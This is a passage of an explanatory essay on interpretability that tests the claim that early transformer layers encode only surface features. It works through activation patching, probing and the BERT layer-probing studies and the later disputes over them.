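# Do early transformer layers encode only surface linguistic features?

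## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Many researchers who study the insides of these models hold that the first layers encode the wording of a text, while only deeper layers encode its meaning and its writer's purpose.

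One common argument for the view rests on an experiment called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two texts, copies part of the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. If a swap in an early layer changes nothing, the researcher concludes that the layer held only surface detail. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the technique to beginners, gives the first part of this inference as a rule: if the output stays the same, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". Concluding that the layer held only surface detail is a much bigger step, because it goes from one piece of information missing at one place to a claim about everything in the layer.

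Even the first half is open to doubt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, states the logic of patching as a rule that if replacing a component's activation changes behaviour, the component is causally involved. The rule doesn't imply that a component is uninvolved when behaviour stays the same. Another component may compensate for the change, just as a building's second power line can keep every lamp lit after the first is cut, even though the first was carrying current.

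"Early layers" will mean roughly the first third of a model's layers, so about layers 1 to 10 in a model of 32.

### One prompt on its way through a model

A model given the message "Be kind: my bat house is done", from someone who has built a wooden shelter for bats, first splits it into tokens, the units of text it works with. This example treats each word as one token and the colon as another, for a total of eight. Real models vary in how they split text. Lincroft and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum".

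The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer revises the vectors in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "done" can take in information from the vectors at "kind" and "house". Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and this running vector is called the residual stream. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The first token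 of the reply is chosen using those probabilities, and the model runs again on the lengthened text for each further token.

A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Be" carries nothing about kindness at any layer. The vector at "bat" cannot encode whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, because "Be kind: my bat" fits both and "house" comes later. The vector at "house" is the first that can encode which is meant. What a layer encodes therefore also depends on position, because layer 3 of 32 can draw on different words at "bat" than at "done".

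### Four kinds of feature

Here, a feature is a property of the text that an activation might encode. Surface features are properties of the wording. For example, a message might have eight tokens, contain a colon or start with "Be". In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) devised ten tests of what a sentence's vector contains. They classed sentence length and the presence of particular words as surface features because anyone can solve such tasks by looking at the tokens, with no knowledge of the language.

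Syntactic features are properties of grammatical structure, for instance that "house" is the subject of "is". But "house" is also the nearest noun before "is", so a model that merely picked the nearest noun would look as if it had worked out the grammar. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem with pairs such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence and John in the second, so picking the nearest noun gives the wrong answer for the second.

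A semantic feature is a property of meaning that stays the same when the text is reworded. It can belong to a word, as when "bat" means the animal, or to a whole text. For example, the message reports a finished piece of work, and it would still do so if it were reworded as "I've completed the shelter I was building". Ambiguous words are useful for testing the claim because their spelling stays fixed while their meaning varies. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) uses sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing".

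Intent-related features concern what a speaker wants or what the model is set to do. Examples are the bat house builder's wish for encouragement, a harmful purpose behind a request, and an instruction to the model to lie. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) defines communicative intent as what the sender was trying to accomplish by sending the message. In Kwon's test messages, two people present a birdhouse in the same closing words, and only an earlier clause shows that one hopes for recognition and the other wants to hear about flaws.

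The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Conneau and colleagues call the distinction between syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary". They classify the number of the subject (singular or plural) as semantic, but another researcher might well call it grammatical. The same measurement in an early layer would then count against the received view under one classification but not the other.

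Intent and wording are also hard to separate. In the bat-house message, only the word "kind" expresses the wish for kindness, so a method that distinguishes "Be kind" from "Be blunt" may be detecting only the difference in spelling. To separate intent from wording, Kwon writes eight phrasings of each intent, trains a classifier on seven and tests it on the eighth.

### Probing, patching and steering

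To probe a layer, a researcher collects its activations on many texts, labels each text with the property of interest, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this the usual, narrow definition of a probe and argues for also predicting activations from properties. Most probes are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. For the bat house example, the researcher would gather messages from people who want gentleness and people who want criticism, train the probe on some of them, and test it on others with new wording. If the probe does well, the intent is decodable at that layer by that kind of probe. Because probing doesn't change the model's computation, the result doesn't show whether the model relies on what the probe found.

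Patching deliberately changes a model's computation by replacing a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. In this example, the donor run is the model's run on "Be blunt: my bat house is done" and the recipient run is its run on the original message. The researcher replaces the recipient run's vector at "done" in, for example, layer 5 of 32 with the donor run's, then runs layers 6 to 32 as usual. The patching effect is the share of the gap between the recipient and donor outputs that the patch closes. It is 0 if the reply stays as gentle as it was and 1 if it becomes as blunt as the donor's. A null patch leaves the measured behaviour unchanged within the stated uncertainty.

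*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends inputs that differ in the information under study and as little as possible otherwise. The two messages here therefore share seven of their eight tokens. The text also cautions that a copied state may not fit its new context and that redundant circuits may exist.

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. One way to get a direction is to average the activations on messages that ask for gentleness and subtract the average on messages that ask for bluntness. The researcher then adds this direction while the model answers a plain message such as "My bat house is done" and checks whether the reply is warmer. According to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), researchers traditionally steered a single layer, but some now steer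 several or all layers.

A warmer reply would show that the later layers respond to the added direction, but not that the model produces a similar direction on its own when it processes an ordinary message. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what the altered component does.

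### Three meanings of "encode"

The claim that layer 5 of 32 encodes the builder's wish for kindness could mean that the information is there in principle, that a simple probe can decode it, or that the model uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find the same division across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, where "representation" can mean information, usable information or information in use. They treat these as separate notions that suit different projects. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is stricter and requires all three of a similar set of conditions. A state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, and exploiting it supports the system's behaviour.

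Presence in principle is a very weak test of what a layer encodes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. The exceptions need specially engineered weights or operations such as quantization. Since the model computes that final state from the states at any earlier layer, the states at all positions of an early layer, taken together, must also identify the exact prompt. Layer 1 therefore already contains whatever the text settles about meaning or intent, just as a printed page does. Baker and colleagues compare such information to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone with the key.

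The idea that meaning "appears" in later layers is also hard to reconcile with this first sense, because processing can preserve or destroy information about an input but cannot create it. If later layers contribute to the representation of a text's meaning, they do so by changing the format of that information, which the second sense covers.

Whether information is decodable depends on its format and on the decoder. When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or the activation may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Researchers favour linear probes partly because they assume that information a linear probe can easily extract is also easy for the next layer to use. This assumption is reasonable, though Baker and colleagues warn that it does not always hold.

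The third sense, causal use, means that changing the information at that place changes the output being measured. Hu and colleagues insist on separating this from the second sense, because a variable can be decodable without helping to produce the behaviour. Whether information counts as used also depends on which output is measured. For example, a patched reply might open with the same "Congratulations" as before but turn critical in its second sentence. A researcher who scored only the first word would conclude that the patch had no effect.

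Suppose that a probe on layer 5 of 32, at "done", identifies the builder's intent even in unfamiliar wording, but a patch at the same spot does not change the reply. "Layer 5 holds only surface features" is then false if "holds" means that a probe can decode the features. If it means that the model uses them, the patch gives no evidence against the statement for that position and that output. Two researchers could therefore report opposite conclusions from the same data. A linear probe can also find nothing where an intervention changes the reply.

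Lu and colleagues designed their study around this ambiguity. A model that gets "John promised Mary to leave" wrong may never have encoded who is leaving, or may have encoded it and failed to use it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which, so they ran a probe and a behavioural test on the same sentences.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that early layers encode only surface features. The weak claim is that surface features are easiest to read from early layers, and that syntactic, semantic and intent-related features become easier to read in later layers.

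The strong and weak claims require very different evidence. Under the strong claim, early layers encode no semantic features, so finding one well-controlled semantic feature in one early layer refutes it for that model. Testing it also requires a definition of "encode". If information only has to be present in principle, the claim is false from the start, and the open question is whether it holds when "encode" means that the information can be decoded or that the model uses it. The weak claim only compares depths, so it would still hold if a probe recovered meaning from layer 2 of 32 with fair accuracy, as long as deeper layers did better. It concerns how easily meaning can be read from a layer, which a patching experiment does not test directly.

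Writers easily move between the weak and strong forms of the claim. The cross-modal steering paper keeps to the weak form, that later layers "tend to encode more complex features", and compares early, middle and late layers without choosing among them in advance. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), which relates model activations to brain recordings, has a section headed "Early layers hold the word, deep layers hold the discourse", but the text under that heading describes a state that gradually absorbs more of the preceding passage with depth. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) includes a check on an explanation of one model's layers that uses the received view as evidence. The check marks a statement as verified partly because early layers' handling of syntax and basic patterns is "a well-established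 general principle".

Researchers can also use the claim to interpret a new result. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) look for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. They subtract the average activation on wrong answers from the activation on the right one, average the difference over fifty questions, and score new answers by how far they lie along the resulting direction. On the choice of layer, they write, "Early layers process syntactic structure; later layers encode increasingly abstract semantic content." They cite Tenney and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT, an older language model, and Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing. Their method works best between 56 and 70 percent of the way through their five models, and they take this as evidence of a transition from syntactic and shallow semantic features to features related to answer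 quality.

However, the seven depths they tried run from 60 to 90 percent of the way through the model, so they tested no early layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the layer they selected, layer 9 of 16, was the shallowest they tested. Their scores can show which of the tested depths suits the method, but not what happens in earlier layers. Their account of those layers comes from the literature they cite, and it is weaker than the strong claim because it says early layers capture some syntax.

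## What a patching result shows by construction

Some patching results follow from the structure of a transformer, so an untrained network would give them too. They include effects of exactly 0 and exactly 1 in early layers. Using patching to judge what early layers encode therefore requires knowing which results could have come out differently.

### Measuring the effect

Written as a formula, the patching effect is:

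effect = (patched output − recipient output) / (donor output − recipient output)

The output is usually a logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. For the bat-house messages, the output could be the logit of "Unfortunately" minus the logit of "Congratulations" as the first token of the reply. Suppose this is +4 for the donor message, which begins "Be blunt", and −4 for the recipient message, which begins "Be kind". A patch that raises the recipient's output from −4 to −2 closes 2 of the 8 points between them, so its effect is 0.25.

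Effects can also fall below 0 or above 1. A patched output of +6 would give an effect of 1.25, which *From Approximation to Emergence* treats as a sign that the patched site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. The formula is of little use when the donor and recipient outputs are close, because dividing by a small gap makes noise look like a large effect.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference more than other measures. It is unaffected by anything that raises both tokens' logits equally, and it reveals partial contributions. Probabilities respond less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Recording only the top token is cruder still. A patch that moves the bat-house logit difference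 from −4 to −1 has an effect of 0.375, but "Congratulations" remains the top token, so a researcher using this measure would report no effect.

The logit difference can mislead because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the recipient's preferred token and so look like a shift towards the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well. The choice of measure can also change which token position seems important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), patches to the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 XL made the last token of a sentence's subject seem more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

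### Patching every position at once

Suppose a researcher copies the donor's residual stream into the recipient run at all eight positions after some layer. The next layer computes its output only from those eight vectors and its fixed weights, so it produces exactly what it produced in the donor run, and so does every later layer. The patched output therefore equals the donor output, and the effect is 1 whichever layer the researcher chooses. This is also true before layer 1, where copying the residual stream is equivalent to giving the model the donor's message.

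*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction over layers that these vectors determine the output, and tests this in two small models. The donor prompt was a question about the capital of Australia, and the recipient prompt was a question about the language people speak in France. Patching at each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M made the model output "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as on the donor prompt. The same was true at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

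Patching the full residual stream at a layer restores the original prediction by construction, because the patch replaces everything the later layers work from. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in an 18-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They recovered about 100 percent of the original prediction at every layer and called this "consistent with a highly distributed representation". The recovery would be the same if the representation were confined to a single vector. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this problem by patching only the last token before the model's choice, on the grounds that "residual propagation makes all-position patching uninformative".

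Gao and Gao (2026) found a less obvious version of the same problem in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts teach a model to label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer. They patched only the label positions, but at every layer, replacing the vectors that carry label information to other positions. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this patch shifted the output by 7.18, exactly as much as swapping the labels in the prompt.

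The match was bound to happen, so it isn't evidence that the label positions hold the crucial information. All other positions have the same tokens in both prompts, so their vectors start out equal. At each layer they take input only from one another and from the patched positions, so they match the donor run at every layer. Gao and Gao point out that this proof holds for a randomly initialised transformer and for any choice of differing positions. Their exact match therefore confirms only that the patching code works. They learned about the model from narrower patches, such as those limited to a band of layers.

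Together, the vectors at all positions determine everything the model computes later. This is true even before layer 1 and even in an untrained model, so every layer contains the information in principle. This is another reason why presence in principle is too weak a test of what a layer encodes.

The derivation also implies that patching all positions of an early layer must change the output if the donor and recipient outputs differ. A null result at an early layer must then come from patching only some positions, or only part of the activation at a position, and its meaning depends on what the researcher chose to patch.

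### Patching where the two runs agree

Before any layer has run, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and, in some models, on the position number. Both bat-house messages end in "done", at the eighth position. Copying the donor's vector at "done" into the recipient run at this stage therefore replaces a vector with an identical one, so the effect is exactly 0. It would be 0 even if layer 1 then computed the writer's intent perfectly. The effect at "Be" is 0 at every layer because "Be" comes before the word that differs.

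After a layer or two, the recipient's vector at "done", *h*, and the donor's, *h* + *d*, may differ slightly. The later layers respond smoothly to their input, so for a small *d* the output changes by roughly *g* · *d*, where *g* lists how sensitive the output is to each number in the vector. As *d* shrinks, this change goes to zero, however much information *h* holds. Both messages are about a shelter for bats and report finished work, so *d* contains none of this shared information. The patch can therefore have no effect even if the later layers rely on all of it.

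Even the writer's intent, which does differ between the runs, might be present but have little effect when patched. If the activations at "done" differ slightly but consistently between kind and blunt messages, a linear probe can scale up the difference and classify the messages correctly. The patch inserts the difference at its actual size, which may be too small to change the output much.

A null patching result is better evidence when the researcher reports how far apart the two vectors were. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) recommend in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that researchers record the internal states an experiment reaches as well as its outputs. Those states determine which explanations the experiment can distinguish, and a researcher can examine them before the outputs.

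### A four-layer example

In a hypothetical four-layer model, the second token, "kind" or "blunt", sets the intent. Attention in layer 3 copies the intent to the last position, "done", and no other position carries it. The first token of the reply depends on the vector at "done" after layer 4. If the donor output is +4 and the recipient output is −4, patching gives the following outputs and effects.

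| Patched position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word ("kind") | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 | −4, effect 0 | −4, effect 0 |
| Last position ("done") | −4, effect 0 | −4, effect 0 | −4, effect 0 | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 |
| All positions | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 | +4, effect 1 |

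Patching the early word after layer 2 makes layer 3 copy bluntness to "done" instead of kindness. Patching the early word after layer 3 doesn't change "done", because layer 3 has already copied kindness there. Patching "done" after layer 2 has no effect, because layer 3 then copies kindness from the recipient's early word.

Patching only the last position, "done", would give nulls up to layer 2. These nulls indicate when information from "kind" is copied to "done", but they don't establish that the model first represents intent in layer 3. Two different models would produce this table. In one, layer 1 turns "kind" into a general representation of a wish for gentle feedback, the same one it would form for "gentle" or "go easy on me". In the other, the vector at "kind" encodes only the word itself until layer 3 derives the intent from it.

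Like a null effect at the last position, a large effect at an early word doesn't establish whether an early layer encodes meaning. In the early word's row, the effect is already 1 before layer 1, when the vector encodes only the token.

Real models show the same handover, though less cleanly. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model reads the option's score from the marker. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, which misled the model, and then patched in vectors from a run with the names in place. On half of their test questions, the effects at selected layers, which they number from 0, were these:

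| Patched tokens | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The handover was slightly more gradual on the other half of the questions. A separate intervention also implicated the same layers. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to the names in layers 14 to 17, the model followed a misplaced name on 16 percent of questions, down from 67 percent.

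But a probe could identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90 percent accuracy from the first layer, even though patching the marker did almost nothing for about a dozen layers. Khan and colleagues attribute the null results to information from the misplaced names reaching the markers again in layers 13 to 16, after the patch. A name is a surface feature, so their result isn't evidence that early layers encode meaning. Laya also differs from most language models in that each position can attend to later ones. Still, the result shows that a null patch doesn't always mean the information is missing.

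Gao and Gao saw a similar pattern with a semantic feature, in a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They replaced one example sentence in the prompt with one from the other class and patched the label token after it, one band of layers at a time. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the full change in the prompt shifted the output by −0.23. Patching layers 0 to 6 shifted it by −0.02, while patching layers 7 to 13 and layers 14 to 20 shifted it by −0.15 each. Their explanation is that the early layers have not yet written the sentence's class into the label token. This leaves open how early the model represents the class at the words of the sentence itself.

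Two other papers use patching as evidence about timing. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama model adds to days, months and hours. Patching the input word stops working after layer 17, so the paper infers that layer 18 copies the word to the last position. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that intent seems to have switched after layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, but warns that patching the whole residual stream can't show that layers 13 to 16 bring the intent in.

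### The direction of the patch

Researchers often call one run clean, because it shows the behaviour under study, and the other corrupted, because they have changed its prompt to remove that behaviour. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean activations they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, and stress that they are not symmetric.

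Their illustration uses two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C is an AND gate, it is on only when A and B are both on, and if it is an OR gate, it is on when at least one of them is. A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run, and the researcher patches only A.

| Circuit | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | A = 1, B = 0, so C stays at 0: null | A = 0, B = 1, so C falls to 0: effect 1 |
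| OR gate | A = 1, B = 0, so C rises to 1: effect 1 | A = 0, B = 1, so C stays at 1: null |

Clean-into-corrupted patching misses A in the AND gate, and corrupted-into-clean patching misses A in the OR gate. In both cases the model uses A.

The AND gate matters especially for early layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's clean output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's clean output does, because the neuron computed that output from clean inputs. A researcher who only patched clean outputs into the corrupted run would credit the later layer alone, although the circuit depends on both.

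OR gates arise when a model has several routes to the same output, or when a later component compensates for a change to an earlier one, which is called self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyzes the case in which several components each carry enough information to flip the output when patched in, yet each can look dispensable when removed alone. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, the effect of patching in a component doesn't limit how large or small the effect of removing it can be, or vice versa.

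A single vector can contain the same redundancy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector (*y*, *y*) that stores one property twice. If a researcher deletes the first copy and the later layers use the second, the output doesn't change, and a new probe can still read the property. Jiang found something similar in small 4-layer transformers trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Deleting the direction a probe had used reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Deleting about 96 of the 128 dimensions, chosen by refitting the probe after each deletion, removed about 95 percent of the models' advantage over guessing. Deleting the same number of random dimensions removed almost none of it. The deletions were in the last layer, so they don't show how early the property appears, but they do show how misleading a null result from deleting a single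 direction can be.

Patching A and B together reveals either gate. Kadu and colleagues take the output with both patched, subtract the output with only A patched and the output with only B patched, and add back the output with neither patched. If the contributions of A and B are additive, the total is 0. With clean values patched into a corrupted run, the total is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate.

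Real components don't always interact this strongly. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the median run, the interaction was only 2.6 percent of the later head's typical effect. Those pairs are in the middle and late layers of a 12-layer model, so early layers would need to be tested separately.

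### The choice of prompts

A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version traces how it handles the prompt's language, and may miss the components that recall facts. To find where the model selects which fact to recall, they would compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

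They recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, partly because these make clean-into-corrupted patches more sensitive. Patching in that direction tends to miss things, so a null result from two very different prompts is weak evidence. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Since "Be kind" and "Be blunt" differ in spelling as well as intent, a researcher also needs a pair such as "Be kind" and "Be gentle", which differ in wording but share an intent. Gao and Gao ran such a control in Qwen3-4B. Replacing an example sentence with one from the other class changed the output by −2.87, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by 0.08, within the margin of error. The model's output therefore depended on the sentence's class rather than its exact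 words.

That control still doesn't show which layer first represents the class. In the four-layer example, patching "gentle" over "kind" before layer 1 would leave the reply just as warm, even though the vector at that point encodes only a word. To find the layer where the model starts to represent meaning rather than wording, a researcher needs evidence of how each layer represents the information, which the output alone can't provide.

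According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts that produced it. For the bat-house messages, a null result at "done" after layer 1 would mean that swapping in the donor's vector there did not change the gap between "Unfortunately" and "Congratulations" when the prompts differed only in "kind" and "blunt". In general, a null result shows, within measurement uncertainty, that the difference tested at that site did not affect the measured output on those prompts.

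## Where probes find surface, syntactic and semantic information

Unlike patching, which tests how later layers use a vector, a probe tests what a researcher can read from it. Training one probe per layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. Papers that place surface features in early layers and meaning in later ones usually cite two 2019 studies that probed BERT layer by layer. BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which each position attends to the words on both sides, and it was trained mainly to predict hidden words. GPT-2, Llama and most current language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

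### The two BERT studies

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes on each layer of the 12-layer BERT-base. They used the ten tests that Conneau and colleagues had devised, and kept their division into surface, syntactic and semantic tasks. Each probe read only one vector per sentence, at a special token that BERT places before the first word. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

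| Task | Class | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 94.2 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 39.4 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 71.3 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
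| Two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Syntactic | 50.3 | 74.4 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 87.6 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 76.7 | 81.4 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A random word in place of a noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two joined clauses in the wrong order | Semantic | 53.9 | 58.1 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

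Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Accuracy on the two surface tasks does peak early, at layers 3 and 4, and then declines. But probes at layer 1 also identified tense with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 63.8 percent for a copy of BERT with random weights and 50 percent for guessing.

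The score of 24.9 percent for word content at layer 1 is low for a surface feature because the probe read the vector at the special token. By layer 1, that token has had only one round of attention in which to collect information about the words, whose own vectors have hardly changed.

Jawahar and colleagues also found that phrase type, a syntactic feature, was clearest in the first layer. They built a vector for each of 3,000 phrases and 500 other stretches of text, sorted the vectors into ten clusters, and compared the clusters with phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase. On a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match), the score was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 12. Some of the layer 1 score may come from individual words, since a phrase that begins with "to", such as "to demonstrate", is usually a verb phrase.

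Their test of subject-verb agreement shows how easy sentences can make early layers seem to encode more grammar than they do. The probe had to predict from the vector at a hidden verb whether the verb was singular or plural. At layer 1 it was right 90.9 percent of the time when no misleading noun stood between subject and verb. With one noun of the opposite number in between, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", it was right only 40.4 percent of the time. That is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the vector mostly reflected the nearest noun. Layer 8 reached 75.7 percent on the same sentences.

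Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large. Six of their eight tasks covered parts of speech, phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, named entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The other two were also about meaning. They reasoned that information might be spread over several layers, so their probes read a weighted mixture of layers.

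They measured depth in two ways. The first, the centre of gravity, is the average layer number under the weights that the probe learned. For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain from each added layer:

gain(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

expected layer = sum of ℓ × gain(ℓ) / sum of gain(ℓ)

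The tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, with parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.

Individual sentences didn't always follow that order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identified Toronto as the target of the action by layer 2 or 3, which is early in either version of BERT. Their label for Toronto changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role was therefore settled before the type of entity, which is supposedly simpler to determine. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT can revise low-level decisions using high-level information.

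### The dispute over the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed both studies and found support for only one of the two proposed boundaries. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9 of 12. Niu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each task's best layer and its place in the order surface, syntactic, semantic, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks.

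They then built their own probe, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each token, and ran it with 20 random seeds. The correlation was 0.503 when the surface tasks were included and 0.134 when they were left out. The layer with the most weight also varied across sentences and seeds. Surface features did tend to appear in the lower layers of BERT, but the probe results did not clearly support placing syntax before semantics.

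Tenney and colleagues' two measures also gave different results. Expected layer correlated very strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), while centre of gravity correlated weakly (0.319). Niu and colleagues argue that an average layer means little for the three most semantic tasks, because their gains are spread across the whole network. In their view, the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being encoded in parallel across all layers.

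They found that in all eight tasks, the largest gain from a single layer came within the first four of 24 layers. In six tasks it came from layer 1, so those six must include at least one of the three most semantic tasks. This counts against the strong claim, although a large gain at layer 1 is partly expected, because a word's vector first includes information about neighbouring words there.

Niu and colleagues also agree with one of their reviewers that the "semantic" tasks on tense and number are arguably grammatical. To identify tense, their probe relied on the verb or on the word fragment that carries its ending, such as "-ed". The high early scores for tense may therefore partly reflect spelling, and they are weaker evidence that early layers encode meaning than the table's "semantic" label suggests.

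### Reading a layer curve

Each point on a layer curve is the accuracy of one probe on one layer. The curve peaks where that kind of probe does best, but the probe may already do well many layers earlier. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, accuracy on tense peaks at layer 9 of 12, but it is already within 8 points of the peak at layer 1 and within 3 at layer 4. Reporting only the best layer would place tense late in the network.

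Averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose adding layer 1 raises a probe's score by 30 points and each of layers 2 to 24 raises it by 1 more. The expected layer is then (30 × 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 24) / 53, or about 6.2, even though more than half the gain came at layer 1. The calculation also leaves out whatever the probe could read at layer 0, before the first layer had run.

A high score can also come from the probe's own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), quoted by Niu and colleagues, asked whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in the activations or has "just learned the task". If the same words appear in the training and test texts, a probe can memorise a label for each word, and then it needs only the word's identity from the activation. Word identity is easy to read from early layers, so memorising especially inflates their scores.

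Researchers check for this with a control task. They shuffle the labels, so that "apple" might get the label that belongs to "hammer", train the probe again, and subtract its new score from the original one. The difference is called selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used it to study how well probes could predict people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. Their score was *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that a probe predicts:

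selectivity = *R*² with real labels − *R*² with shuffled labels

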